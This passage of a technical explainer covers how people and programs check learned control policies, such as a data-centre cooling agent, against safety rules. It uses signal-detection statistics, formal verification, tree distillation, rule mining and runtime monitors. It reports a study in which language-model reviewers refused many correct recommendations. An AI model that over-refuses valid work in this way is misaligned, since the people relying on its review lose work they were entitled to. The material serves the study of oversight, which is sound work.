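- weak check: d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.20) = −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59
- strong check: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.20) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12

A d′ of 0 means operators refuse both kinds of agent equally often. At 0.59 the two curves overlap heavily, and at 2.12 they are mostly separate.

The threshold has its own measure, the criterion:

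c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means a tendency to approve and a negative c a tendency to refuse. The weak check has a c of 0.55. If a manager tells these operators to be stricter, c might fall to −0.55 while d′ stays at 0.59. They would then approve only 20% of faulty agents and 40% of compliant ones. An approved agent would be compliant with a probability of 94.7%, but the data centre would reject 540 of its 900 compliant agents. Stricter instructions alone would not make the operators better at telling faulty agents from compliant ones. The affirmation bias in the experiments on written rules is the same kind of tendency.

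Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured both quantities in five language models that reviewed restaurant recommendations. Half of the recommendations broke one of the customer's requirements, and a customer review on the screen always revealed the error. The researchers added accounts of how an assistant had supposedly checked its recommendation. In the condition where the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the results for no account and for the most elaborate one were:

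| | No account | Most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Faulty recommendations refused | 99% | 100% |
| Correct recommendations refused | 39% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.42 | 2.68 |
| c | −0.94 | −1.58 |

The models were no worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, but their accuracy fell because they judged more recommendations to be bad. Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error costs about 15 times as much as a false alarm. In a data centre, an overheated hall could easily cost that much more than another review of a sound agent.

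Small studies can produce an infinite d′, because z has no finite value for a rate of 0% or 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Operators who refuse 20 of 20 faulty agents then have a refusal rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

### From the violation to the refusal

The approval rates do not show where a check fails. For that, the developer needs to know how many violations the summary reveals and how many of those the operators notice:

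share found = share revealed × share noticed among those revealed.

If the summary reveals 70% of violations and operators notice 40% of the ones it shows, the check finds 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. Operators who noticed every violation shown would raise that to 70%, while a summary that revealed every violation would raise it only to 40%. The operators' reading therefore limits the check more than the summary does. Raising the share they notice by 20 percentage points brings the total to 42%, while raising the share revealed by the same amount brings it to 36%.

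A second operator improves the check only to a limited extent. If a summary shows 70% of all violations and two operators each independently notice 40% of those shown, at least one of them notices 64% of those shown, or about 45% of all violations. Adding more operators cannot raise this above 70%. Two operators with the same training will probably also overlook the same lines, which makes the second even less useful.

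The share of violations that operators notice has to be measured on real summaries, because operators will score higher on practice examples with one glaring line than they would on a 40-line tree. The share of violations that the explanations reveal needs a separate test, because people can respond to a false explanation as well as to a true one. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) notes that most studies with people do not thoroughly verify beforehand that their explanations are faithful, and so may measure only a placebo effect.

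Operators can also refuse a faulty agent without finding its violation. Suppose each faulty agent has one violation, and operators refuse 20% of the agents in which they find nothing, the same rate as for compliant agents. They refuse 28% of faulty agents because they found the violation and another 14% (0.2 × 72%) without finding it. The total, 42%, is close to the weak check's 40%, but a third of these refusals would identify nothing for the developer to repair. In the restaurant study, the models identified the broken requirement in 98.1% of their correct refusals. A study of operators should also report how often correct refusals identify the broken requirement.

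### Scoring explanations by repairs

Testing operators is slow and expensive. In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark in which a language model does the work of a developer. The model, called the coder, receives a broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use as often as it likes within a budget. It can read the source code, run experiments and retrain the agent before submitting a repair. With P for an agent's performance,

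repair score = (P after repair − P broken) / (P clean − P broken),

limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a cooling agent scores −100 without its fault, −180 with it and −120 after the repair. The repair recovers 60 of the 80 points lost to the fault, so its repair score is 0.75. If a coder without an explanation method brings the agent to −140, that repair scores 0.5, and the explanation is credited only with the difference of 0.25. The benchmark also has a coder that receives a description of the fault, as the third group of operators does.

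One of the planned environments is a simplified data centre, for which Rachum and colleagues list three faults:

- an agent that trained on summer weather has to work in winter
- a temperature sensor reads 5 °C too high
- the agent switches its settings back and forth, which saves electricity at each moment but breaks temperature limits over several steps

The planned experiment has at least six runs for each combination of fault and method. Its predictions are that different methods will help with different faults, that a coder who knows the fault will not always repair it perfectly, and that at least one method will make at least one repair worse by pointing to a real symptom instead of the cause.

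EvalXRL is a design without results, so it provides no evidence yet about which explanations help. Even with results, it would not measure the operators' check, because the coder knows that every agent is broken and sees no compliant agents that it could reject by mistake. The score may also be unreliable for rare violations. If the fault at rack 36 lowers an agent's performance only from 1,000 to 998, a chance variation of 2 points changes the repair score by 1. The design allows other scoring functions, so a developer could count rule violations instead.

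### Whether a model can stand in for an operator

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared 14 language models with the participants in five earlier studies of explanations. They used rank correlation to measure how closely each model's ranking of the explanations matched the participants' ranking, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The average correlation was 0.65. For the study closest to debugging, in which healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier, it was 0.57, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.64.

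These correlations are coarse because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a model that ranked them at random would match people's ranking one time in six. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 4.8, which Rachum and colleagues give as an example of a coder for EvalXRL, had a correlation of −0.50 on the classifier study, although the interval runs from −1.00 to 0.51.

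A model can rank summaries correctly without matching the operators' approval rates. Suppose operators refuse 40% of faulty agents with summary A and 60% with summary B, while a model refuses 85% and 95%. The model ranks the summaries correctly because its errors, 45 and 35 points, differ by less than the 20 points between the operators' refusal rates. A developer who used the model's 95% would calculate a 99.3% probability that an agent approved with summary B is compliant, but the operators' 60% gives 94.7%.

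Other research points to the same limit. In an experiment on political headlines, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models can recover whether an effect exists and its direction, but not necessarily its size. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven models to reproduce most conclusions of one study of explanations, but the agreement varied with the model and with whether it had access to its earlier answers.

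Models may err in the opposite direction from people. The models in the restaurant study tended to reject good work, while people judging written rules tended to approve bad rules. The tasks were very different and the restaurant study had no human group, so the comparison is only a reason for caution.

Rachum and colleagues would use the benchmark as a filter until someone has compared the coder with people, and they suggest an interview study with about 12 software engineers. They argue that an explanation that fails with a model is unlikely to help a person. That may not hold for pictures and videos, which people can take in quickly. The video was the most successful explanation in the Ms. Pacman study, but a developer who filtered with a model that handles video poorly might have discarded it.

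### How such a study can mislead

The planted faults may be so obvious that operators would catch them without the summary. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people firmly rejected a model trained on wrongly labelled examples, but they relied overwhelmingly on its visibly wrong predictions rather than on the heat maps. Similarly, anyone would refuse a cooling agent that lowered the cooling whenever a rack was hot. The developer should test the faults on a few operators who have only the recordings, and include some that most of them miss. Faults from the plant's own history are also useful, since invented ones rarely resemble problems such as a mismatch between the software versions used in training and in operation.

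The share of faulty agents in the study may differ from the share in use. If half of the agents in the study are faulty, an approval under the weak check means a 57% probability of compliance, not 92.3%. The developer can correct this by putting the real share into the formula, but only if operators behave the same way when faults are rare, which they may not. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a prevalence effect, in which people miss more of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare. In its field experiment on a medical labelling platform, people missed fewer when the practice cases with known answers contained a balanced mix. That suggests training operators on many faulty agents but testing them at a realistic rate. Such a test requires more decisions, since collecting 100 about faulty agents takes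 1,000 in total at a 10% fault rate and only 200 at 50%.

Satisfaction ratings are easier to collect, but they can favour the wrong summary, as they did in the Ms. Pacman study. Towers and colleagues cite two other studies of agents with different goals in which people performed poorly but were highly confident.

A study that leaves out the group without explanations can miss harm that the explanations cause. If operators with the summary approve 60% of faulty agents, those without it might have approved only 45%. Rachum and colleagues cite ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark in which a language model uses explanations to predict behaviour. No explanation method on that benchmark did better than having no explanation.

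## What automatic checks can take over

Once the engineer has turned a domain rule into a formula, a program can look for violations without anyone reading a policy summary. The program can do this in three ways, and passing the check means something different in each.

| Method | What it needs | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The policy's internal numbers and, for outcome rules, a model of the plant | No covered start state leads to a violation within the time limit | A real violation, or a calculation that was too rough |
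| Search and sampling | A way to run the policy on chosen states | The program found no violation in the states it tried | A real violation, if the state can occur |
| Runtime monitoring | Live readings from the plant | No violation so far | A violation that has happened or that the monitor predicts |

### Proving a rule for groups of states

The cooling agent's 40 readings have too many combinations to test one at a time, so a proof covers whole groups of states. One group might contain every state in which rack 36 is between 27 and 30 °C and all other racks are between 20 and 25 °C. If a program can calculate that the network gives "lower" a smaller score than "hold" throughout the group, it has checked infinitely many states at once.

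Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for neural networks that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Their method works as follows:

1. The program describes the possible start states as a group with flat sides, such as a box.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest probability that the network gives each action anywhere in the group.
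3. If these two numbers are too far apart, it splits the group and calculates them again for each part.
4. Using a model of the environment, it finds a new group containing every state that each action could lead to.
5. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, then works backwards to find the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Suppose the agent lowers the cooling with a probability between 0.02 and 0.05 in one group and otherwise holds it. If lowering leads to a group with a failure probability of at most 0.4, and holding leads to one with at most 0.01, the worst case is

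0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295.

Bacci and Parker prove that the real failure probability is never higher than the bound calculated this way, but it may be much lower. In one of their tests, an agent had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The bound was 63% with rectangular groups and a shortcut that merges overlapping ones, but 0 with eight-sided groups. The agent was therefore safe for all 20 steps, and the 63% came entirely from rough grouping. An operator who receives a high bound should ask for a finer calculation before rejecting the agent.

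The method is slow. The networks tested had only two inner layers of 32 or 64 units. On the hardest task, balancing a pendulum described by two numbers, the program could check at most six steps within a three-hour limit. The cooling agent is larger, with 40 readings and layers of 256 units. Bacci and Parker also assume that an action always has the same result in the same state, which is not true of a plant exposed to the weather.

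An action rule is easier to prove because it needs only the second and third steps. To prove that the agent never lowers the cooling while a rack is hot, the program covers all the hot states with groups and checks the network's choice in each group.

There is also a trade-off between the variety of rules a method can check and the size of the system it can handle. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the methods that support the widest range of temporal rules replace the environment with a finite set of discrete states, which is unrealistic in most cases and can produce a huge number of combinations. Methods that scale better support fewer kinds of rules, such as staying inside a safe region.

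### Trees are easier to prove than networks

Decision trees suit this kind of proof because each leaf already defines a group of states that share a single action. In a tree ensemble, each tree scores every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total score.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli et al., ECAI 2024) groups states by whether statements such as "a rack is hot" are true. For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the policy can move from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no path through the groups leads from a start state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. If a path exists, it may combine moves that could not all occur in a single run, so the method adds statements to split the groups until it finds either a proof of safety or a real violation.

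The solver, Veritas, is designed for tree ensembles but accepts only limits on single variables, and a condition such as "rack 12 is hotter than rack 13" involves two. Jain and colleagues handle such conditions by adding trees that subtract a large penalty from an action's score wherever the condition is false, so the solver never picks a state that breaks it. On all but the smallest problems, Veritas was at least ten times faster than two general-purpose solvers.

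The researchers trained the ensembles to imitate neural networks on tasks such as stacking blocks and moving aircraft parts through a warehouse. The ensembles usually performed about as well as the networks, and the program often checked them orders of magnitude faster. It proved several ensembles safe, some within seconds, but had not finished checking the original network after 12 hours.

A failed proof can also help repair a tree. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) follows groups of states through a tree policy until one reaches an unsafe state. Training from that point would be useless because the failure has already happened, so VESPA traces the group back several steps and retrains the tree, starting half of the practice runs from these earlier states. For a car that has to climb out of a valley within 200 steps, this turned an unsafe tree into a provably safe one in 53 of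 60 runs.

Balancing a pole on a cart was harder. Retraining raised the average number of steps the program could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with the ten steps Bastani and colleagues had proved for their VIPER tree. None of the trees with near-perfect reward had a proof for all 200 steps, and one had a proof for only 27, so a high reward is poor evidence that a safety proof will succeed. Some of these trees may still keep the pole up, because the program overestimates which states a tree can reach and may report a failure that cannot happen.

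### When a proof about a tree covers the network

As the VIPER tree for Pong showed, a tree can behave differently from the network it imitates. If the network still controls the plant, a proof about the tree applies to the network only if the two behave the same way in the situations relevant to the proof.

If the network and the tree choose the same action in every state the tree can reach from the permitted start states, the proof holds for both. From the same start state, they take the same actions and have the same possible next states, so the network can reach only states that the tree can reach. For an action rule, they may choose different actions, as long as the network avoids the forbidden action in every state the rule covers.

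Fidelity on sampled states cannot establish either condition. Summary A has 99.8% fidelity, and a program would immediately prove that it complies with the rule, even though the agent it describes breaks the rule. A program could instead try to prove that the tree and the network agree on every state in a group, but that requires the slow calculations on the network that the tree was supposed to avoid.

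Jain and colleagues found a case in which a safety proof for imitations of a network did not hold for the network itself. The network steers a small robot and sometimes drives it into a wall. They trained tree ensembles to imitate the network on a million randomly generated states, then chose those with the highest fidelity on 10,000 others. The program proved these ensembles safe, so an operator who saw only the proof would have approved a robot that sometimes hits a wall. In the last step before the wall, the ensembles turn while the network drives forward, which the researchers consider a coincidence of training.

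In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) claim that safety properties verified on decision trees transfer to the networks they imitate. They trained a team of five simulated drones to find three targets on a grid while exchanging messages. For each drone's network, they trained a tree of about 1,800 decision nodes to imitate it, with an average fidelity of 97.9%. The program PRISM calculated how likely the trees were to satisfy each of 18 rules. The trees met the required probability for 16 of them, including all five safety rules.

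To test the transfer, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Rule | Required probability | Calculated for the trees | Measured for the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
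| The team captures all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| The team makes a coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The networks did slightly better than the trees on every rule in the table. But the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, not the proof. Someone who only wanted to know how often the networks collide could have run the 10,000 episodes without making any trees. The comparison also leaves out two of the five safety rules, those on deadlock and staying in contact.

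Farooq and Iqbal do prove a limit on how far the networks can differ from the trees. If p is the probability of a violation calculated for the trees, ε the share of decisions on which tree and network disagree, and H the number of steps, then

probability of a violation by the networks ≤ p + H·ε.

The limit holds because a network's run can depart from the tree's only after a disagreement, and the chance of a disagreement within H steps is at most H·ε. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, H·ε is 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit is uninformative here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To guarantee a collision probability below 1% when p is 0.3%, ε would have to be at most 0.007/200, or one disagreement in about 29,000 decisions.

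They attribute the good transfer of the safety rules to where the tree and network disagree. Only 7% of the disagreements were in states where two drones were within two squares of each other. This is reassuring only if such states are common. These disagreements make up about 0.15% of all decisions. If 10% of decisions involve a nearby drone, the tree and network disagree in 1.5% of those cases, but if only 1% do, the rate is 15%.

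Even the calculation for the trees is partly an estimate. It examines two drones at a time and represents the others by statistics from 1,000 recorded runs. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the largest error from this at 1.68 percentage points. That is larger than the 1% limit, so they can't be right that the result would still be well below the limit. They do state that their method verifies an approximation of the networks and that they do not claim provably conservative bounds.

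The tree can still be useful when the network stays in control, because a violation is much easier to carry over from the tree to the network than a proof is. If the program finds a hot state in which the tree lowers the cooling, the developer can run the network once on that state to see whether it breaks the rule too.

### Mining rules and enforcing them

For a network too large to prove anything about, a developer can search for violations or other weaknesses. LEGIBLE, the tool from *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, takes its starting points from the agent's own behaviour:

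1. It runs the agent for 600 episodes and learns short rules about which actions the agent takes or avoids. It keeps the rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of states.
2. It extends each rule to related situations, using metamorphic relations supplied by someone who knows the domain. In Pac-Man, "do not go north if there is a wall to the north" becomes four rules, one for each direction.
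3. It runs the agent again and forces it to follow the extended rules. If the average reward rises significantly, the agent had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in the related ones. LEGIBLE reports this as a weakness.

The researchers tested five trained agents in each of eleven environments, six of them Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. They compared LEGIBLE with changing actions at random and with enforcing randomly generated rules. The figures show how often each kind of test revealed a weakness:

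| Environments | Random actions | Random rules | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Pac-Man levels | 0–2% | 0–4% | 8–16% |
| Five driving tasks | 1–9% | 0–24% | 5–16% |

LEGIBLE did clearly better than random rules in Pac-Man, where turning the map by 90 degrees does not change the correct behaviour. In three of the driving tasks, random rules revealed more weaknesses. The researchers suggest that their relations may not have suited those tasks, or that the agents had faults of another kind. In the weakest case, LEGIBLE's 5% is hard to distinguish from chance, because the significance test allows some false positives.

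Combining the helpful rules raised the average reward in all eleven environments. The gain was largest in one highway task, where the reward rose from 48.1 to 193.8, while training the agent for twice as long raised it to only 74.3. In the intersection task, the reward rose only from 11.5 to 12.7.

For the cooling agent, LEGIBLE might learn "do not lower the cooling when rack 12 is hot" and extend it to all 36 racks, including rack 36, where the fault is. But it could still miss the fault. In the first month of records, any rack was hot in only 60 of 8,640 states, or 0.7%, so LEGIBLE would discard the rule for falling below its 1% threshold. LEGIBLE also defines a weakness as a loss of reward. The agent lowers the cooling with one hot rack because it estimates that doing so will earn more reward. If that estimate is right, forcing the agent to obey the rule would reduce the reward, and LEGIBLE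 would report no weakness. A developer checking a safety rule should lower the threshold and count violations instead of measuring reward.

### How many clean tests are enough

Manganaris and colleagues point out that when a search finds no violations, this does not by itself prove that the agent follows the rules. With a random sample, the developer can at least calculate how common violations could still be.

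Suppose the developer retrains the cooling agent to remove the fault, tests it in n independent hot states and finds no violation. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for n clean tests.

For 200 tests, this gives the 1.5% from the earlier log example. The developer needs about 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to 0.1%.

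| Independent hot states without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this would allow in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | about 31 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 in 5 years |

The last column assumes that hot states occur as often as in the earlier log, which had 200 in about five weeks. At that rate, the plant would take almost a year and a half to produce 3,000, even if every record counted as independent. The developer would therefore have to use a simulator. Retraining also restarts the count, because the old tests were of a different policy.

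The bound applies to the average violation rate over the states in the sample. If rack 36 is the only hot rack in one test state out of 2,000, an agent that breaks the rule in every such state has a violation rate of 0.05%. It would pass all 3,000 tests about 22% of the time. The developer can set a separate bound for each rack, but that takes 3,000 tests per rack, or 108,000 in all.

### Monitoring the agent at work

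Proofs and tests take place before the agent runs the plant. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the rule while the agent runs. It receives the current readings, a record of the recent past and the action the agent is about to take.

For an action rule, the monitor can block a forbidden action before it causes harm. If a rack reading is above 27 °C and the agent chooses "lower", the monitor replaces this with "hold". For a rule this simple, the block makes a proof about the network almost unnecessary, provided the sensors are right. But blocking actions also changes how the plant behaves, so the developer has to check the outcome rules again with the block in place. For example, if the agent keeps choosing "lower", the monitor would hold the cooling at the same level for hours while a rack stays hot.

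For an outcome rule, a simple monitor reports a violation only once the deadline has passed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot policies, describes monitors that predict violations several steps ahead. They forecast the next readings and allow for past forecast errors. Suppose 95% of past forecasts of a rack's temperature were wrong by less than 1.2 °C. If the forecast for the 10-minute deadline is 26.1 °C, the real temperature could be as high as 27.3 °C, so the monitor gives a warning.

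The 95% figure applies only while new cases come from the same pool as the old ones. If new servers or a retrained agent change that pool, the developer has to measure the errors again.

Even a correct warning can come too late. Suppose a rack's fan fails just after the 14:05 reading, when the rack is at 26 °C, and the temperature then rises by one degree a minute. The servers shut down at 35 °C, nine minutes after the failure. Extra cooling takes six minutes to reach the rack, so the warning must come within three minutes of the failure to prevent the shutdown.

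| | Readings every five minutes | Readings every minute |
|---|---|---|
| First reading above 27 °C | 14:10, at 31 °C | 14:07, at 28 °C |
| Extra cooling reaches the rack | 14:16 | 14:13 |
| Servers would shut down | 14:14 | 14:14 |
| Result | Two minutes too late | One minute to spare |

A monitor should therefore warn while a safe response is still possible. Some of the robots in the survey follow a new plan only if it ends in a safe stop. If the planner finds no such plan, the robot finishes the previous one and stops. A data centre cannot stop, but its monitor could switch to full cooling or the old control system while that can still work.

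If a warning leads to a call to the operator on duty, it has to come even earlier. Wan and colleagues note that such calls must be early enough to prevent failure but selective enough to limit the work for people. If the agent makes one decision every five minutes, a monitor that gives a false warning in 1% of decisions would call the operator about three times a day.

The monitor also relies on the same instruments as the agent, so a stuck sensor gives both the same wrong reading. Adding an independent sensor would help more than improving the monitor's formula.

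### What is left for people

Machines are better at the part of the check that people did badly in the experiments, which is ruling out every harmful run that a rule or a policy allows. They can also return a specific violation for someone to examine. The cooling engineer does not have to read a whole policy to decide what to do about one state. For example, the program might return three cases:

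- Rack 36 is at 29 °C, all other racks are cool, and the agent lowers the cooling. The engineer recognises a dangerous fault, and the developer retrains the agent.
- The outside air is at 35 °C while every other reading is typical of January. The engineer says this cannot happen, and the developer excludes such states from the next search. The exclusion is now an assumption of any proof, so someone has to write it down.
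- One rack is at 27.1 °C, its sensor is accurate to half a degree, and the agent lowers the cooling. The engineer must decide whether to retrain the agent, change the limit or accept the behaviour.

A program cannot settle the third case, because the answer depends on how much risk the data centre will accept to save electricity. A program also cannot detect what a rule leaves out. In the case of the failed fan, holding the cooling steady obeys the original action rule, so neither a proof nor a search for violations of that rule would show the engineer the case. People therefore also need to see some runs that pass, especially from unusual conditions such as equipment failures.

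This work is still necessary when a language model writes the formula. Wan and colleagues describe two systems in which a model turns a robot's task into constraints that a program can check. One of them tests whether the generated code runs, but neither checks the constraints against what the task requires.

Wan and colleagues consider human judgement the closest measure of what a task is meant to achieve, but also costly and sometimes subjective or inconsistent. Two engineers may disagree about the rack at 27.1 °C, and a tired engineer may start accepting every violation as borderline. The data centre can reduce these risks by having two people judge such cases separately and by mixing in violations already known to be dangerous.
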